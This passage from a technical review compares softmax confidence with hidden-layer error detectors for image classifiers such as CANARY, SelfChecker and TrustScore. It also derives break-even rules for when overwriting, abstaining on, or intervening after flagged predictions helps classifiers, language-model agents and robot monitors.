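If two detectors check the same classifier on the same data, the error rate *e* is fixed, so AUGRC ranks them in the same order as AUROC. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues tested.

Another weakness of the excess area is that it still depends strongly on the classifier's error rate, which makes it a poor way to compare detectors across classifiers. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point this out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* and suggest dividing the excess area by that of a random ranking. This doesn't change the order of two detectors on the same classifier, because both are divided by the same number.

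### Distances between hidden-layer vectors

Many detectors measure how far a new activation vector lies from those of the training images. Some, including SafetyCage, use the Mahalanobis distance from the average of a class, while nearest-neighbour methods use the distance to the closest training vectors. TrustScore compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class.

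Shin and Kim tested these scores on ImageNet classifiers, each in 77 settings. Seventy-five are artificial corruptions, with 15 kinds at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
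|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

Confidence performs best on all three. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance is worse than guessing. Given one correct and one wrong prediction, the wrong one gets the more trustworthy score more than half the time. The pattern has exceptions, such as Swin-B, another vision transformer, where TrustScore beat confidence on images with simulated bad weather (0.831 against 0.820).

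How often TrustScore matches or beats the classifier's own confidence depends heavily on the metric. Over five networks and 385 settings, it did so in 130 settings by e-AURC but in only 17 by AUROC. Presumably, it leaves fewer errors than confidence does among the most trusted predictions, where errors affect e-AURC most, but ranks the rest less well.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) ran a similar comparison on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with a classifier that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Softmax confidence detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.923. The distance from an image's hidden-layer vector to the average vector of its predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822. Combining this distance with confidence and entropy gave 0.881, so adding the hidden layer made the detector worse than confidence alone.

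The combined score did worse than confidence mainly when many images were flagged. When each detector flagged the least trusted half of the images, confidence missed eight errors and the combined score missed 34. When each flagged only 1,000 images, a tenth of the total, confidence caught 425 errors and the combined score caught 422, so precision (about 42%) and recall (about 60%) were practically the same. The difference would therefore matter mainly to an operator who wants the unflagged half to be almost free of errors.

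Gogulapati trained only one classifier and used a crude distance that ignores how activations vary together. The combined score came from a logistic regression fitted to 76 errors. Logistic regression is designed to estimate the probability of an error rather than to rank predictions well, and Gogulapati suggests that this may explain part of the loss. The result is therefore as much a test of how to combine two scores as of whether hidden layers contain anything useful.

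### What confidence ignores, and what it already contains

Hidden layers should help because softmax confidence reduces the 768 activations in ViT-B/16's last hidden layer to a single number. At any activation vector, confidence changes fastest in one direction, and small steps in the 767 independent directions perpendicular to it barely change confidence. Two images can therefore have the same confidence but quite different activations.

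Shin and Kim call this a blind spot, but they note that the geometry only allows for extra information about errors and doesn't show that any exists. To look for it, they built detectors using different combinations of three choices: which directions to keep, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with all training images or only those of the predicted class.

Comparing images only with the predicted class had by far the largest effect, raising the detectors' AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they were used alone. When Shin and Kim combined the detectors with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, which they call conditional redundancy. They argue that training pushes the classes apart in the directions that the output layer uses, so a distance in the full space mostly measures how clearly an image belongs to its class, which confidence already measures.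 A detector's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to confidence.

A better question is whether the extra score can separate right from wrong predictions that have the same confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked it about a different kind of detector, one that makes six small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and checks whether the predicted class survives. They proved that a change can alter the prediction only if

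lead of the top class ≤ √2 × size of the change in the class scores

where the lead is the gap between the two highest class scores before softmax. The classifier's output already contains the lead. The test can therefore add information only if, at the same lead, the scores of wrong predictions move more than those of right ones. On ordinary images they hardly did: the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. Across 201 evaluations, the detector did worse on average than confidence in every family of models, while needing several extra runs of the classifier per image.

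The exceptions were cases where the confidence itself was distorted. The test added information on images with artificial noise, but the gain did not carry over to kinds of corruption the detector had not been trained on. The test also separated clean images from adversarial ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. These results fit the idea that the test is otherwise redundant with confidence, since an extra signal can add most when confidence is misleading.

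### How CANARY works

CANARY is designed to keep only the information in the hidden layer that the classifier's confidence doesn't already contain. It needs no further training of the classifier and works in four steps.

1. Take the last-layer activations of all correctly classified training images and use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove those directions from every vector. On ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 dimensions, and the remaining part of a vector is its residual: r = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ), where h is the activation vector, μ is the average vector and the columns of V are the removed directions.
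2. For a new image, find the correctly classified training images of the predicted class and measure the distance from the new residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among theirs. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
3. Turn the distance into a percentile, s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Turn softmax confidence into a percentile, s_m, in the same way, using the share with lower confidence. Both are close to zero for suspicious predictions.
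4. Combine them with a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and flag the prediction if the result is low:

S = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

Only the weight, *w*, needs labelled errors. Shin and Kim choose the value that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images. Fitting one number requires few labelled errors, and if the residual is useless, *w* can rise towards 1 and leave confidence almost unchanged.

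The weight was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, and this difference greatly changes how much the residual affects the score. Suppose an image's confidence is at the 40th percentile and its residual is farther from its neighbours than those of 98% of correct predictions. Compared with a residual at an average distance, this one lowers the score as much as a drop in confidence from the 40th to the 34th percentile would if the weight is 0.95, or from the 40th to the 10th if it is 0.70.

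Step 2 uses neighbours because the distribution of residuals varies between networks. In ViT-B/16 they roughly follow a bell curve, but in EfficientNet-B4, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B extreme values are much more common. A method that assumes the same distribution for every network will fit some of them badly, which was also the suspected problem with SafetyCage.

Step 1 seems less important than the theory implies. Shin and Kim varied the number of removed directions from none to 90% of the total, and the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, where CANARY's gain is large, removing anywhere from zero to 512 directions changed it by less than 0.001. They explain that combining the scores cancels the redundant part. If so, the full activation vector would do about as well, and removing directions mainly saves storage and time.

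### CANARY's results

Across five networks and 385 settings, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002, compared with up to 0.133 for TrustScore and up to 0.438 for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. This is good evidence that adding CANARY does little harm, but 375 of the settings are corrupted versions of the same photographs, so the 385 results are far from independent.

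The average gains are small. The last column translates the change in AUGRC into errors, averaged over all thresholds.

| Network | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, CANARY | Fewer unflagged errors per 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 10 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 20 |

Flagging errors by confidence alone misses about 980 errors per 10,000 predictions on ViT-B/16 and about 1,550 on EfficientNet-B4. CANARY reduces these misses by 0.2% on ViT-B/16 and 1.3% on EfficientNet-B4.

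CANARY helps most where confidence ranks predictions poorly, a pattern that Shin and Kim call the headroom law. They tested it on two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in the last stage of training. CANARY added 0.08 points of AUROC to the version whose confidence ranked predictions better and 0.42 to the other. An operator can therefore measure the AUROC of confidence on labelled validation images and predict roughly whether CANARY is worth adding. It adds little overhead in any case. On ViT-B/16, it stores about 0.6 gigabytes of training vectors and takes about 50 microseconds for a single image.

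Even the larger gains leave the hardest cases mostly unsolved. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 network's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, and CANARY raised it to 0.556. Shin and Kim acknowledge that one reason CANARY can miss a confident error is that an image that looks typical of the wrong class also has a normal-looking residual.

fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, had a higher AUROC than CANARY on two CIFAR-100 classifiers (0.801 against 0.796, and 0.800 against 0.788). On ImageNet, though, fDBD's AUROC was as much as 0.066 below that of the classifier's own confidence. CANARY would be the safer choice for anyone without enough labelled errors to test both methods on their own classifier.

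### A large gain over a weak baseline

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, July 2026) reports a much bigger advantage for hidden layers. Its method treats the activations at five points in a ResNet-50 as signals, like sound recordings. It breaks each signal into frequencies, adds statistics such as the mean and variance, and feeds the results to a small recurrent network that estimates whether the prediction is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the method's average AUROC was 79.0%, compared with 50.5% for softmax confidence and 55.7% for the best of the seven baselines.

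The 79% average comes from three training runs that scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two detectors worked well and one did no better than guessing. With only three runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean extends from about 16% to beyond 100%, a range that includes guessing. A builder with labelled errors could train several detectors and discard the ones that failed, but would then have to test the chosen one on fresh data.

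The baseline is a worse problem, because its AUROC of 50.5% means that confidence was useless, yet confidence normally works well on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured about 93%, Gogulapati 92%, and Jaeger and colleagues 94% for a classifier about as accurate as Arunan's. These studies also tested natural errors, so Arunan's suggestion that such errors are hard to detect probably doesn't explain the low score. There was probably a mistake in the baseline or the test data. Against a normal baseline of about 93%, one of the two successful runs would be slightly worse than confidence and the other slightly better.

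Other details in the paper give reason for doubt. Arunan used natural errors from the validation set both to train the detector and to evaluate it. If these were the same images, the high scores may partly reflect memorisation. Removing the main frequency analysis raised the AUROC of the first run from 90.9% to 95.8%. "Spectral drift", the change in frequencies between layers that is the paper's central idea, was only 1.9% higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. If drift followed a bell curve in both groups, a difference that small would give an AUROC of about 54%. The whole method scored 51.9% on the smaller ResNet-18.

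Rounding can also make confidence look worse at detecting errors than it is. If the top class score is more than about 17 above all the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the softmax confidence to exactly 1, so all such predictions tie and can't be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of the model's confidence was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit ones. A hidden-layer detector could therefore appear to beat confidence by nine points only because of rounding. Even with 16-bit numbers the AUROC was 69%, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain Arunan's baseline.

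### What the benchmarks found

Jaeger and colleagues were the first to compare methods from the separate research fields on a wide range of failures, including unfamiliar varieties of known classes, corrupted images and entirely new classes. None of the published methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range. The Mahalanobis distance was designed to detect new classes and did well on some of them, but on ordinary CIFAR-10 images its AURC was about 50% higher than that of softmax confidence.

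ConfidNet, which estimates confidence from hidden activations, had mixed results. Its AURC (lower is better) was about half that of softmax confidence on medical tissue images but more than double on wildlife photographs. ConfidNet did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Results on the tissue images varied so much between training runs that the researchers averaged ten runs.

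The same study shows why AUROC alone can mislead when a method changes the classifier. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier 50 times with random neurons switched off and averages the answers. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate. AURC, which reflects both effects, was lower (better) for dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Someone choosing a complete system for those datasets would prefer dropout if they could run the classifier 50 times per image.

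Later work has mostly narrowed the exceptions. The 2026 benchmark *From Misclassifications to Outliers* gives a system two scores with separate thresholds, one to reject unfamiliar inputs and one, usually softmax confidence, to reject likely errors. The extra score helped a lot when the unfamiliar inputs differed greatly from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar. Part of the benefit is built into one of the measures, which takes the best F1 score over all pairs of thresholds. Adding a second score can never lower that maximum, because its threshold can be set to let every input pass. An operator without labels can't search for the best pair this way.

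Some published gains over softmax confidence are larger than is mathematically possible. Totakura and Chakraborty compare softmax confidence with MetaErr, which reads the image instead of the hidden layers. They compare the two at matched coverage, which is a fair design. Their CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 64.08% of images, so at 80% coverage even a perfect detector could raise its accuracy only to 64.08/80, or 80.1%. They report 80.07% for MetaErr, which would make it almost perfect, and 81.10% for MetaErr combined with confidence, which is impossible. The combined figure for CIFAR-100 at 30% coverage is also above the maximum (78.15% against 77.2%). Until someone explains these numbers, they aren't evidence of an improvement over confidence.

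### Does SelfChecker's advantage survive?

Xiao and colleagues report SelfChecker's recall and false-positive rate at only one threshold, so its full ranking of inputs can't be compared with those of other detectors. They chose thresholds for ConfidNet and Dissector that maximize F1 on validation data, which is reasonable but puts each detector at a different operating point.

SelfChecker's advantage over ConfidNet still holds, because it had higher recall and a lower false-positive rate for all ten image classifiers. Making ConfidNet strict enough to match SelfChecker's false-positive rate could only reduce its recall further. SelfChecker also beat Dissector on both measures for six classifiers. For the other four, Dissector caught more errors but raised more false flags, so the published figures don't show which is better.

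SelfChecker's evaluation did not compare it with softmax confidence, but a rough comparison across studies makes SelfChecker look far better. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier that is wrong 7.9% of the time, SelfChecker had a recall of 52% and a precision of 88%. One of Gogulapati's confidence thresholds, on a classifier that is wrong 7.1% of the time, had a recall of 42% and a precision of 47%.

But ConfidNet also did very well in SelfChecker's experiment, with a recall of 50% and a precision of 81%, and Jaeger and colleagues found it only slightly better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. The errors of the classifier in SelfChecker's experiment may have been easy to detect. If so, softmax confidence might have done nearly as well as ConfidNet, and SelfChecker's advantage over softmax confidence would be modest.

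SelfChecker's rates imply about 472 flags per 10,000 images for this classifier, of which 413 are actual errors. An easy direct test would be to flag the 472 predictions with the lowest softmax confidence and count the errors among them. If there were fewer than 413, the difference would be SelfChecker's gain from using the hidden layers.

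## When acting on a flag makes the classifier worse

A detector whose flags are mostly correct can still lower a classifier's accuracy when flagged predictions are replaced, because the replacement for a wrong prediction is often wrong too. SelfChecker, for example, suggests a replacement class with every flag. About 86% of its flags on one CIFAR-100 classifier were correct, yet accepting its replacements reduced the classifier's accuracy from 66.79% to 66.16%.

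### The break-even rule

Suppose a system overwrites every flagged prediction. Write *p* for the detector's precision, *r* for the repair rate and *b* for the break rate (*r* stood for recall in the earlier formulas). The repair rate is the share of flagged wrong predictions that the replacement makes right. The break rate is the share of flagged correct predictions that it makes wrong. A flag falls on a wrong prediction with probability *p*, and the system then gains a correct prediction with probability *r*. It falls on a correct prediction with probability *1 − p*, and the system then loses one with probability *b*. The average change in the number of correct predictions per flag is therefore

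p × r − (1 − p) × b

This is positive only if

p > b / (r + b)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. If 80 of 100 flags are correct, and the replacement fixes a fifth of the real errors but makes every correct prediction it replaces wrong, the system gains 16 correct predictions and loses 20. The break-even precision here is 83%, so 80% isn't enough.

With two classes, overwriting flagged predictions improves accuracy whenever more than half of the flags are right, because switching always repairs a wrong answer and breaks a right one. With more classes, overwriting can replace one wrong prediction with another, so the flags may need to be more precise. If overwriting breaks every falsely flagged prediction and repairs a fraction r of the flagged errors, the break-even precision is 1 / (1 + r). That is 50% only if every flagged error is repaired, and it rises to 67% if half are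 repaired, 80% for a quarter and 91% for a tenth.

A replacement that can match the original prediction has a lower break rate. Suppose a second, slower classifier reclassifies each flagged image, keeping 90% of the correct predictions and fixing 40% of the wrong ones. The break-even precision is then 10 / (40 + 10), or 20%, so even a mediocre detector would help.

The rule also has a form in odds, which shows how it depends on the classifier:

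caught errors per false flag > b / r

The left-hand side usually falls as the classifier improves, so a correction step that used to help can start to do harm after developers update the classifier.

So far every error counts the same. If a repair is worth G, a break costs L and handling a flag costs h whatever the outcome, acting pays only if

p > (b × L + h) / (r × G + b × L)

With a repair rate of 13%, a break rate of 100% and no handling cost, the break-even precision is 88% if a repair does as much good as a break does harm. It falls to 43% if a repair does ten times as much good as a break does harm, as it might when the repaired error is a missed cancer and the new one is a needless biopsy. It rises to almost 99% if a break does ten times as much harm as a repair does good.

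Even this version assumes that swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car, which makes a milder mistake if it reads a 30 speed-limit sign as a 20 than if it reads a stop sign as a 30. A system that replaced milder errors with worse ones would do damage that accuracy doesn't measure.

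### What SelfChecker's replacements did

Replacing the classifier's prediction with SelfChecker's turns every falsely flagged prediction from right to wrong, a break rate of 100%. SelfChecker flags an image only if its own best class differs from the classifier's, so when the classifier is right, SelfChecker's class must be wrong.

Xiao and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy with and without the replacements, but not how many errors SelfChecker repaired, which can be calculated from their other figures. VGG-16 misclassified 3,321 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. SelfChecker's recall of 84.22% implies 2,797 caught errors, and its false-positive rate of 6.57% implies 439 false flags, all of which became new errors. The number of correct predictions fell by 63, so the replacements must have repaired 439 − 63 = 376 errors. This repair rate of about 13% gives a break-even precision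 of about 88%, slightly above the actual 86%.

The table gives the same calculation for six of the ten classifiers. Everything except the last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Classifier and images | Precision | Repair rate | Break-even precision | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, MNIST | 73% | 77% | 56% | +0.34 |
| ConvNet, FMNIST | 87% | 21% | 83% | +0.21 |
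| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 34% | 75% | +0.24 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 15% | 87% | +0.18 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 86% | 13% | 88% | −0.63 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 83% | 17% | 85% | −0.67 |

With VGG-16, the CIFAR-10 detector had clearly lower precision than the CIFAR-100 one, but its replacements raised accuracy from 92.17% to 92.41% because they corrected about a third of the errors it caught. The MNIST detector had the lowest precision of the six but produced the largest gain.

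These figures illustrate the rule but don't test it, because the repair rates are calculated from the changes in accuracy and so must agree with them. The changes are also small. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, SelfChecker repaired about 131 errors and introduced 107 new ones. If repairs and new errors were equally likely, about one in eight tests of this size would show a gap of 24 or more. The loss on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain by chance, especially since it appeared with both classifiers.

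Xiao and colleagues argue that even a 0.2-point gain would matter in a self-driving car, which makes tens of decisions per second. They couldn't test replacements on driving, because their data recorded only whether each steering angle was normal.

The break rate depends on what counts as a flag. On FMNIST with ResNet-20, SelfChecker's first vote flagged 402 errors and 323 correct predictions, and its second check kept 376 and 91 of these flags, respectively. The final flags had a precision of about 81%, against a break-even precision of 79%. The first vote had a precision of only 55%, but its break-even precision was also lower, about 54%, because the second check withdrew most of the false flags before they did any harm. The gain is six images either way. A published precision can be compared with a break-even figure only if both refer to the same set of flags.

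### Why errors are easier to find than to repair

SelfChecker can flag an error if most of the selected layers indicate a class other than the classifier's answer, whichever class that is. To correct the error, those layers have to indicate the right class. Xiao and colleagues give this as one reason for the losses on CIFAR-100, where each prediction has 99 alternatives.

Their other reason is a shortage of data. SelfChecker chooses layers separately for each pair of predicted and true classes, because a 1 is easily mistaken for a 7 but rarely for a 2. Ten classes give 90 pairs in which the prediction is wrong, and 100 classes give 9,900. If VGG-16's error rate was about the same on the 10,000 held-out images as on the test images, CIFAR-10 had about nine errors per pair and CIFAR-100 had about one for every three pairs. Xiao and colleagues found that replacements raised accuracy only when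 the held-out data had more than 200 images per class, and CIFAR-100 had 100.

The number of classes explains only part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the smaller ConvNet had a repair rate of 15%, about the same as the two CIFAR-100 classifiers. Picking one of the other classes at random would have repaired 11% on CIFAR-10 but only 1% on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 replacements beat chance by much more. The ConvNet gained accuracy mainly because its detector raised few false flags.

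In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues studied Arachne, a method that adjusts a trained network's weights to remove a frequent type of error. Arachne seldom repaired errors that the network had made confidently, and most of the correct predictions it broke were ambiguous. If the same holds when flagged predictions are replaced, acting on flags for low-confidence predictions would ​fix more errors but also break more correct predictions. Confident errors, which a hidden-layer detector might catch when softmax confidence misses them, would be the hardest to fix.

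Ishimoto and colleagues predicted which correct classifications Arachne would break (AUROC 0.931) and which errors it would repair (AUROC 0.768). But two of the four features they used, the loss and the probability of the true class, can't be computed without the correct label, so an operator couldn't use the same predictors on new, unlabelled inputs.

### Withdrawing a prediction instead

A system that abstains doesn't need to identify the correct class, so its flags can be much less precise and still be useful. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) proves how much less precise they can be. It studies rules that withdraw a classifier's prediction of a class when some condition holds, such as a car classifier labelling the same photograph both "Toyota" and "American". The conditions come from knowledge of the subject, labels at another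 level of a hierarchy or other models. None uses hidden layers, but the theorems are probability identities that hold for any kind of flag.

Precision and recall in these theorems describe the classifier. The precision P of a class is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right, and its recall R is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. Suppose a rule withdraws a share *s* of the predictions of one class, and a share *q* of the withdrawn predictions were wrong. In the language of error detection, *q* is the precision of the flags within that class. Then

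change in P = [s / (1 − s)] × [q − (1 − P)]

The classifier's precision rises only if *q* exceeds 1 − P, the error rate it already had on that class. In other words, the flags only have to beat random selection. The price is a loss of recall:

loss of R = (1 − q) × s × R / P

For example, a classifier labels 1,000 journeys as bus trips, and 800 of the labels are correct. The data contain 1,000 actual bus trips, so precision and recall are both 80%. A rule then withdraws 100 of the labels, 60 of them wrong. Precision rises to 760 out of 900, or 84.4%, and recall falls to 76%. If only 20 of the withdrawn labels had been wrong, the rule would have made the classifier worse, because precision would have stayed at 80% and recall would have fallen to 72%.

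Relabelling is more demanding. Shakarian and colleagues show that moving the withdrawn predictions to another class can raise that class's precision only if the share that truly belong there exceeds its current precision. Suppose that of 100 withdrawn journeys, 40 were bus trips, 35 were car trips and 25 were train trips. If the classifier's precision on car trips is 80%, relabelling all 100 as car trips will lower it, because only 35% of them are car trips.

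The example also shows why detection often succeeds where correction fails. "Bus" is wrong for 60 of the 100 journeys, so the flags are useful. But bus is also the most common true class among them, so any other single label would be wrong more often. Relabelling them all as car trips repairs 35 predictions and breaks 40. With a repair rate of 35 out of 60, the flags would need a precision of 63% to break even, and their precision is only 60%. A correction can't do better without further information that separates the car trips from the bus trips.

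The theorem on relabelling concerns the precision of one class, however, and overall accuracy can rise even when that precision falls. If 50 of the journeys had been car trips and 30 bus trips, relabelling them all as car trips would still have reduced precision on car trips, but the classifier would have made 20 more correct predictions.

Detection was also easier than correction in earlier experiments with such rules. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) classified GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train journeys. One condition in its rules was a speed higher than any in the training data for the predicted class. For one network, the rules detected errors with a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 78.0%, but correction raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 76.0%. For another, precision was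 98.7% and recall 98.2%, but correction left accuracy unchanged at 75.5%.

The difficulty of correcting errors cannot explain a gap this large. Replacing each flagged label with one of the other four classes at random would correct about a quarter of the caught errors, which would raise the second network's accuracy to about 81%. Either the correction rules applied to very few of the flagged journeys, or the detection and accuracy figures come from different data.

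Xi and colleagues got larger gains when the rules used information that the network lacked. They left walking and car journeys out of the network's training data, so it could never predict either. Once they gave the rules a fifth of the available examples that included those classes, accuracy rose by 17 to 18% to about 65%.

### The same flags under three actions

The table shows the results of three actions taken on SelfChecker's flags for the two VGG-16 classifiers. The figures for abstention and review are calculated from SelfChecker's recall and false-positive rate. In the last row, a person is assumed to identify 95% of the flagged images correctly.

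| Action on a flag | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 66.8% |
| Overwrite with SelfChecker's class | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Abstain | 95.8% on the 95% of images answered | 92.3% on the 68% answered |
| Ask a person | 95.8%, after 493 reviews | 93.1%, after 3,236 reviews |

On CIFAR-100, flags that lower accuracy when the system overwrites the flagged predictions are very useful when it abstains or asks a person instead. A reviewer with a repair rate of 95% and a break rate of 5% has a break-even precision of only 5%. The main limit on review is the workload. At precision p, an operator reviews an average of 1/p flags to find one error, which is 1.2 flags at a precision of 86% but 14 at 7%. False flags may also reduce trust in the detector. A reviewer who has dismissed a dozen in a row may stop looking closely, which lowers the repair rate even though the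 detector hasn't changed.

In a later paper, Xiao and colleagues agree that human involvement is ideal, but they favour automatic replacements because people aren't always available. Their case is stronger where the classifier makes many errors, as on adversarial examples, where SelfChecker++ raised average accuracy from about 49% to 70%. It reclassifies a generated image, which adds information instead of only reusing the original activations.

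Abstention has costs that accuracy doesn't show, and Guerin and colleagues propose three measures to capture them. Safety Gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, Residual Hazard is what remains, and Availability Cost is the useful work that the system loses. If every error is equally dangerous and every false flag equally wasteful, they reduce to familiar rates, with *e* as the base error rate:

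- Safety Gain = recall × e
- Residual Hazard = (1 − recall) × e
- Availability Cost = false-positive rate × (1 − e)

A monitor can have a positive Safety Gain even if it can't tell errors from correct predictions. Guerin and colleagues built a monitor from the third-layer activations of a small CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on images with altered brightness. It had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. Those figures imply that it flagged 23% of the errors and 23% of the correct predictions, the same rates expected from flagging 23% of the images at random. By Shakarian and colleagues' first theorem, withdrawing the flagged predictions would leave accuracy on the rest unchanged.

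False flags can disrupt a moving vehicle far more than a count of images implies. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stops it when the camera image has too little contrast or when detected objects appear implausibly. The monitor did well frame by frame, catching about 76% of the pedestrian detector's errors and flagging about 9% of the correct frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%. A single flag ended the run, and at 9% per frame, independent flags would stop a car after about 11 of 220 frames. The simulation exaggerates the loss of driving time, because a real car could set off again.

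Abstaining can also be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone looks for a safe place to make an emergency landing, and a monitor rejects sites that seem to contain roads or buildings. If it rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when counting only the unsafe sites it rejected, but about a third when measured by where the drone landed, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only worse ones. A designer therefore has to check what the system does when it abstains before treating false flags as harmless delays.

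Later studies of safety monitors, including *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), have adopted the three measures. A survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), describes running the same simulated scenario with and without the monitor to identify the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a vision system for landing aircraft made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the sources of error, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. If both figures are shares of images, only about one rejection in four was justified, barely better than the one in five expected from random rejection.

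### Interrupting an agent or a robot

Interrupting a long task can spoil work that was going well, whereas overwriting a label affects only one prediction. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues studied this in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) using language-model agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. A small critic model read each step and estimated whether the task would fail. If it predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

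They derive a rule with the same form as the break-even rule, but its terms mean something different. Intervening helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

where *p* is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* is the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successes that it disrupts. Here *r* combines the critic's recall with the repair rate, and *d* combines its false-positive rate with the break rate. An operator can therefore estimate the effect of the whole system without measuring the precision of the flags.

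The critic distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.94. But when the system undid flagged actions, one agent's success rate on a set of difficult questions fell from 64% to 38%, while another's stayed at 70%. Part of the harm came from interrupting at all. A third agent succeeded on 57% of the questions without interventions, 49% with interventions at random moments, and 51% with the same number of interventions guided by the critic.

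Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention. In a pilot on simulated household chores, an agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of failures and disrupted 56% of successes. At those rates, intervention helps if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, so the rule predicted a benefit. In the full test, the best form of intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. This is a better test of the rule than SelfChecker's figures, because the prediction was made before the result was known. But at that failure rate, a pilot of 50 tasks would include only five or six successes, so it would measure the disruption rate very roughly.

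*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates the costs of acting on alarms for simulated robot arms. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot stops, resets and starts the task again. A reset counts as one unit of cost, and the time of a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a unit. One robot failed in 13.7% of attempts, always by running out of time at step 220. A simple monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress, caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average.

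Stopping a failing attempt at that point saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. A false alarm loses about 1.24 units because it requires a reset and a new attempt, so it cancels the benefit of about 14 caught failures. These figures give a break-even precision of 93%. The monitor's precision was about 66%, and using it was worse than never intervening. To break even, it could interrupt at most 1% of successful attempts, but it interrupted 7%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a false-positive rate of only 2.0 to 3.3% across the two main robots.

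Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five standard detection measures, including AUROC, to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks, but none of the 15 combinations showed a lower cost than never intervening. Some of the good scores meant little because every failed attempt lasted until the time limit, so an attempt's length alone was enough for an AUROC of 1.

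One kind of monitor that used the robot model's hidden layers ranked failures well. But with a threshold meant to interrupt 5% of successful attempts, it interrupted 26.5% of them in the test and added half a reset per completed task. It did better on deliberately weakened robots that failed more often, where it reduced resets slightly in three of six tests. The largest reduction, 0.04 resets per task, came where the robot failed 34% of the time.

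Responding more gently to the same alarms also helped. The extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13 when the robot let go of the object, drew back its arm and carried on instead of starting again. That still wasn't enough to show a benefit on the two main robots. The simulated failures wasted only time, and a monitor could save much more where a failing robot might break something. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried choosing the thresholds to minimise cost, but for five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on the test data.

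## A worked example: correcting skin-lesion, prostate and pet classifiers

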